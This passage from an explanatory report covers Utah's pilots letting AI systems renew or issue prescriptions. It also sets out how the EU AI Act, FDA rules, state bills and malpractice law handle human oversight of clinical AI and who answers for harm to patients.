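Utah signed a second agreement, with Legion Health, in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Legion's AI may renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, but cannot diagnose a patient, start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce lists antipsychotics and benzodiazepines among the excluded drugs. The AI must stop and call in a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

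Legion's agreement, unlike Doctronic's, sets minimum rates of agreement between physicians and the AI. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the agreement rate must be above 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the rate must be above 99%. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

Doctronic's first-reviewer figure of 91% and its more lenient figure of 97% would both have failed the first test. The comparison is rough because the two companies may count requests for more information differently, but it shows the importance of a number that the earlier agreement left out.

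A pass mark based on agreement can also reward poor reviewing, since physicians who approved everything would produce a perfect score. Utah could guard against this by requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors. For Legion, these should include cases where the AI missed a patient's indirect description of suicidal thoughts, because the safeguard works only if the AI recognises what the patient means.

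### First prescriptions for acne

Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026, this time with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest in prescribing, because its AI can diagnose acne and issue a patient's first prescription.

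A first prescription needs more judgement than a renewal because no clinician has already chosen the drug, so Nolla's AI can prescribe only mild treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It uses facial images and structured questions to choose among approved treatment plans. Having severe acne, being pregnant or breastfeeding, or being under 18 blocks the prescription or sends the patient to a clinician.

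Nolla's stages resemble Doctronic's, but descriptions of them conflict.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, with daily review afterwards | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after they go out |
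| 3 | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly |

If stage one requires two physicians to approve each prescription independently, one careless reviewer cannot release it alone. In Doctronic's published figures, however, a renewal counted as appropriate if either physician approved it.

To leave stage one under the Office's rules, a pilot must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no hard stops in hundreds of cases. The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, but physicians can reasonably choose different creams for the same mild acne. The hard-stop requirement is more closely tied to safety, but it is harder to show that a pilot meets it. If one applicant in 20 is pregnant or has another condition that should stop the AI, a group of 300 would include about 15 such people. Even if the AI stopped for all 15, its long-run miss rate could still be 18%. Nolla could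 test the stops much faster with several hundred invented patients who should each trigger one.

The company Nolla reports that, before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in real cases. Like Doctronic's figure, this measures agreement rather than safety.

The rules for responding to harm have become stricter. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for reporting an injury, but in the newer pilots that diagnose or begin treatment, the company must report a severe injury or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. Such an event also returns the whole system to prior approval. Independent auditors will examine the AI's decision logs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to give them data with patients' identities removed.

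### Where the pilots stand

While Utah officials draft a law for such systems, each pilot still depends on its own agreement.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 listed drugs | Phase one in about August 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Agreement signed in March 2026; current phase unclear |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe for it | Beginning stage one in October 2026 |
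| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | Not yet started on 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Plan pelvic floor therapy | Not yet started on 8 October 2026 |

Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, noted that the October pilots could operate without human review in their later stages. Doctronic has published no results from renewals that its AI issued alone, so the evidence from the pilot so far is almost all about physician-approved renewals rather than an autonomous agent.

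Doctronic's twelve-month term ended on about 24 October 2026. Its agreement permits one extension of up to a year, although the Office's general guidance allows two. Doctronic had to apply for an extension at least 30 days before the term ended, and the Office had to decide before the term ran out. In late October, the Office's guidance still listed October 2026 as the end date and described any continuation as the Office's decision.

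It is unclear whether the Office granted an extension. If it did not, the licensing division's promise has lapsed and the AI is no longer allowed to authorise renewals. Doctronic would also have had to give the state a final report by late November, covering any injuries, complaints and legal action.

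## What do laws and professional bodies require, and who answers for harm?

Doctronic's agreement relaxes particular state rules for one company for a limited time. Other developers, and the hospitals that use their agents, have to follow the general law, which is changing in Europe and the United States.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developer of a system (the "provider") and on the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"), which for a clinical agent would often be a hospital. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. According to the compliance guide *The EU AI Act*, these are likely to include many tools for diagnosis, decision support and triage. An agent that renews prescriptions would probably be high-risk too.

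Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. For a patient on an insulin infusion, a button that only cut the power to the pump would not be enough.

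Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still scored worse when they received wrong advice. Even if a hospital trained every reviewer about automation bias, they could still catch few errors, and the article does not require anyone to measure their catch rate.

The EU AI Act does not generally require a clinician to approve each action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 does require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain biometric identification systems. Supervisory monitoring of a prescription-renewal agent might therefore comply, provided the people watching it could recognise a dangerous pattern and stop the agent in time. National laws on who may prescribe could still forbid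 the arrangement.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's logs and make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. The hospital must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

That last duty overlaps with the four conditions for meaningful oversight, but it calls for "support", which is less specific than time. A hospital that gives its reviewers 36 seconds per request may be failing to support them, though a court or regulator would have to decide. According to the guide, the fine for breaching the high-risk duties can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

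The guide gives August 2026 as the date when these duties become enforceable, but the EU has since postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices.

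A prescribing agent that qualifies as a high-risk medical device would therefore fall under the August 2028 date. The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, so the developer must still show that the device is safe and performs as intended. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study the guide cites felt ready for the Act.

### When does the FDA treat an agent as a device?

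The United States has no comparable law for AI as a whole. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most clinical AI as medical devices, under a system built for products that don't change. Whether software is a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do.

Congress exempted some decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As HIT Consultant (2025) notes, the software must meet four criteria to qualify. In outline, they are:

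1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about care.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The exemption covers software that gives advice much more easily than software that acts. A program that suggests renewing apixaban and shows a physician the latest kidney test could meet all four of its conditions. An agent that sends the prescription itself seems to fail the last two, because no professional receives a recommendation or has a chance to review it.

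In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria. It had previously expected software to offer a list of options, so a tool that gave one specific recommendation did not qualify. According to Kovrr, a risk-management software vendor, giving a single recommendation no longer disqualifies a tool by itself. Supporters can fairly argue that invented alternatives don't help when guidelines point to one treatment. But the change also allows more software to reach hospitals without FDA review, and a clinician who sees only one recommendation has nothing to compare it with. An agent that acts on its own still does not count as decision support.

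For AI that does go through FDA review, a predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve defined changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a renewal agent's plan allowed its developer to retrain the model to recognise more descriptions of bleeding. The plan might let the developer release a new version if it escalated at least 99% of a fixed set of bleeding cases and missed no more cases of any other danger than the previous version. Adding a new drug or replacing the underlying language model would probably need a separate application unless the plan covered it. Such a plan could prevent the problem in Doctronic's agreement, which lets the company change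 its system without returning to prior approval. However, these plans bind only developers whose products the FDA has reviewed.

The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that the FDA has so far not intervened in the state prescribing pilots, although both federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. The FDA has signaled that it would not intervene in Utah, but this is much weaker than approval because the agency can change its position and has not vouched for the system's safety. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

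According to a critique published by Penn LDI, the FDA has largely sidestepped generative AI. The agency had not authorised any generative models when the critique was published. Some products fit the exemption for decision support, and companies worked hard to keep others from being classified as devices. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the FDA to oversee generative AI according to its risk, so an agent that prescribes would get closer scrutiny than a program that drafts notes.

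### State laws and Utah's draft

State laws now cover some uses of AI in health care. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on the subject in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe laws that limit autonomous clinical decisions, require patients' informed consent or restrict AI in therapy. Other laws require human oversight when insurers use AI to deny coverage.

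These laws do not specify how well an agent has to perform. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a Newsweek conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said nobody knew.

Utah's draft "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" goes further than most in defining human review. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted it on 24 November 2026, after working on it with Representative Dave Shallenberger. It is intended for the 2027 legislative session but has no bill number, and the Office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic describes three classes of system, which would apply to a blood-pressure refill roughly as follows.

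| Class | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | Prepares the renewal and waits for a physician |
| Directive | Acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the result | Sends the renewal, which a physician reads the next day |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Sends the renewal, which a physician may never read |

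Review is meaningful if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not count:

- checking only a sample of the outputs
- checking an output only once the patient has received it
- making sure merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the whole form
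- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- relying on a clinician whose caseload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of each output

Only the first of Doctronic's three phases could pass this test, because it requires prior approval. The draft would allow the other two only under a sandbox agreement like Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses that a company in its sandbox must still obey every law that the agreement does not adjust.

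The line between the second and third classes is less clear. A directive system acts before the provider reviews its decision, which is too late for the review to be meaningful under the draft's definition. The main difference seems to be the written protocol. The ambiguity may matter little in practice, since both classes would need a sandbox agreement.

The fifth excluded practice is the most useful, because it covers the physician who approves 300 renewals without opening a chart. But Nonalgorithmic's account of the draft gives no maximum workload or minimum time per case. A hospital that allows three minutes per case could not be sure it complied, and one that allows 36 seconds could argue that it complied because its reviewers work quickly. The definition also covers the conditions of the review but not its results, so a hospital would still need to plant errors to find out whether a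 review that meets the definition protects patients.

The draft would also require a hospital to answer six questions in writing about every AI tool it runs:

1. Which version is running?
2. Which of the three classes does it belong to?
3. Which patients does the hospital use it on?
4. Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it?
5. Who learns of a failure?
6. Who is legally responsible?

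The first answer would help a hospital notice an unannounced update, and the fourth resembles the scope of practice that Liu and Liu propose. The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence. A hospital could not require clinicians to use an AI tool as a condition of employment, which would give some protection to those who did not want to supervise one.

Federal policy is moving in a different direction from Utah's. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs, although Utah would expect hospitals to obtain that information before using one. Senator Bill Cassidy has drafted a bill under which Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, would test paying for AI that does clinical work independently. If the bill became law, hospitals could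 have a financial reason to use the kind of system that Utah wants to keep in its sandbox.

### What professional bodies want

The American Medical Association published a governance framework for agentic AI in October 2026. It requires evidence to support an agent before the agent performs clinical functions, and the agent must keep performing well afterwards (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The framework's four questions concern which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. For apixaban renewals, a hospital would have to decide whether the agent can read a prescription correctly and whether it may renew the drug for a patient who has just left hospital. The hospital would also have to name the person or company that answers for a mistake.

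The questions are sensible, but a committee could answer all of them without measuring a catch rate or deciding how many errors are too many. The Association also represents physicians, who have a professional and financial interest in keeping a central role. Its advice may still be right, but regulators should ask for the same evidence from physicians who want to keep a task as from companies that want to take it over.

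State medical boards, unlike the Association, can discipline physicians. In December 2026, their national federation called for tighter oversight and more accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. Landi (2026) notes in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that the effect depends on whether individual boards adopt the recommendations.

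Hospitals have also set up their own oversight bodies. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* cites a December 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation in which 84% of responding healthcare organisations had an AI governance committee. The patchy monitoring in the 2024 hospital survey suggests that having a committee does not mean a hospital monitors its models.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed?

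In the United States, a patient who sues a clinician for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. A hospital may be liable for its staff's negligence and for its own, such as ignoring repeated warnings about a system. A developer may be liable for a defective product, but American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim against the developer of a defective system without proving negligence. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

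The American rules are harder to apply to autonomous agents, because the clinician may never have seen the case. Slides on a State of Utah site describe supervision, liability and any standard of care for AI as unsettled. Doctronic's agreement protects its named physicians from some licensing action, but it doesn't settle who would compensate a patient.

Under Utah's draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard if the system had shown nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the developer or the hospital, including for how they chose, configured or monitored the system.

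The draft is stricter about systems that act before a clinician reviews the case. It would treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, and a patient could sue them for malpractice. If several parties control the same system, the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. No sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability. The table shows how these rules might apply to a harmful apixaban renewal, although a court could decide differently.

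| What went wrong | Who might have to answer |
|---|---|
| A physician approved the renewal despite an abnormal kidney test on the screen | The physician, because the error was detectable |
| A physician approved it, but the system did not show the telephone note about the patient's fall | The hospital or developer, if it should have connected the notes; the physician, if a reasonable one would have looked for them |
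| The agent sent it without review after an update made the model ignore bruising | The developer and anyone else who controlled the agent |

Being able to recover full compensation from any one controller is a strong protection for an injured patient. The patient would not first have to work out whether the model, its settings or the hospital's data caused the error, and the companies could argue about their shares of the liability later.

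Contracts can change who pays for harm. If a hospital has signed an indemnification clause, a promise to cover the developer's losses when a patient sues, the developer could lose in court and the hospital would have to pay. On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association released a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets indemnification clauses. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the Association's earlier guidance for organisations that use clinical AI. Large hospitals may be able to refuse an indemnification clause, but a small clinic may have to accept one unless the law forbids it.

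The Cicero Institute's model bill would make the company offering an autonomous system a licensed provider. Nonalgorithmic quotes a clause that creates a provider–patient relationship when a patient relies on the service, which would remove one obstacle to a malpractice claim. Like Utah's draft, the bill would make the company answer for harm, but it would let autonomous systems into ordinary practice much more easily. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

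The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) requires a two-thirds vote of a governing board for any rule that restricts what AI may do. This puts the safeguard on the wrong decision, because restricting an agent should need less evidence than giving it more authority. The American Medical Association rejects part of the idea behind the act. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, it announced a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's license.

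### The moral crumple zone

Even if the law names a responsible person, that person may have had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest an automated system may similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice for the situation they suddenly faced.

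A physician who must approve 1,000 renewals in ten hours is in a similar position. The hospital chose the workload and the developer chose what appears on the screen, but the physician signs the prescription. Requiring a human signature could then make care look more accountable without making it safer, and give the hospital and developer less reason to fix the system.

In *Policy Work*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answers this objection by aiming to hold responsible the person or company that actually made the decision, even when someone else would be simpler to blame. Under Utah's draft, an overloaded physician's approval would not count as meaningful review, so a hospital could not use it to present an autonomous system as an assistive one. The draft's presumption would also protect a physician who had no reasonable way to detect the error.

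The protection shouldn't be complete, because a physician who ignores a warning on the screen has made a real decision. But the boundary depends on what a jury considers "reasonably detectable", and hindsight can make an error look obvious. The experiments with wrong advice could help, since they show that competent physicians often miss errors when a system answers confidently. A hospital's own results with planted errors could be even more relevant, because if its reviewers usually miss a certain kind of error, the hospital would find it harder to claim that one physician was unusually careless for missing it.

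The draft's definition of a controller could create a new crumple zone because it includes people who have the "authority or practical ability" to set up the system, restrict it or switch it off. Nonalgorithmic points out that this might include the hospital. Read literally, it might also include a nurse who can pause an insulin agent. The drafters probably don't intend to make that nurse liable for the full cost of an injury, but the wording could discourage hospitals from giving staff a stop button. The final text could avoid this by excluding employees whose only control is the power to pause the system in an emergency.

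The EU AI Act regulates the conditions of oversight. A hospital that appoints an overseer without training, authority or support breaches its own duty, regardless of any mistake the overseer makes, so it is harder to blame the failure on one person. But fines under the Act do not compensate the patient, and the Act does not determine how a court should divide the damages. The Association's framework would divide responsibility more explicitly, but it doesn't bind courts or companies.

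Fear of blame can also weaken a reviewer's authority to disagree with the system. Nonalgorithmic describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but was 48.8% when participants learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms.

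The participants were mock jurors, and the study concerned a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with AI, not one who wrongly followed it. Still, a physician who expects more blame for overruling the system has a reason to approve doubtful cases. Telling jurors how often the system is wrong seems to reduce that pressure, so hospitals have another reason to measure and record the agent's error rate.

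Whether a clinician reviews a case before seeing the AI's output may also affect how people assign blame. In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A hospital that asks clinicians to decide before they see an agent's recommendation could log both decisions and the information on the screen at the time. If a patient sued, the log would show whether the clinician had a real opportunity to catch the error.
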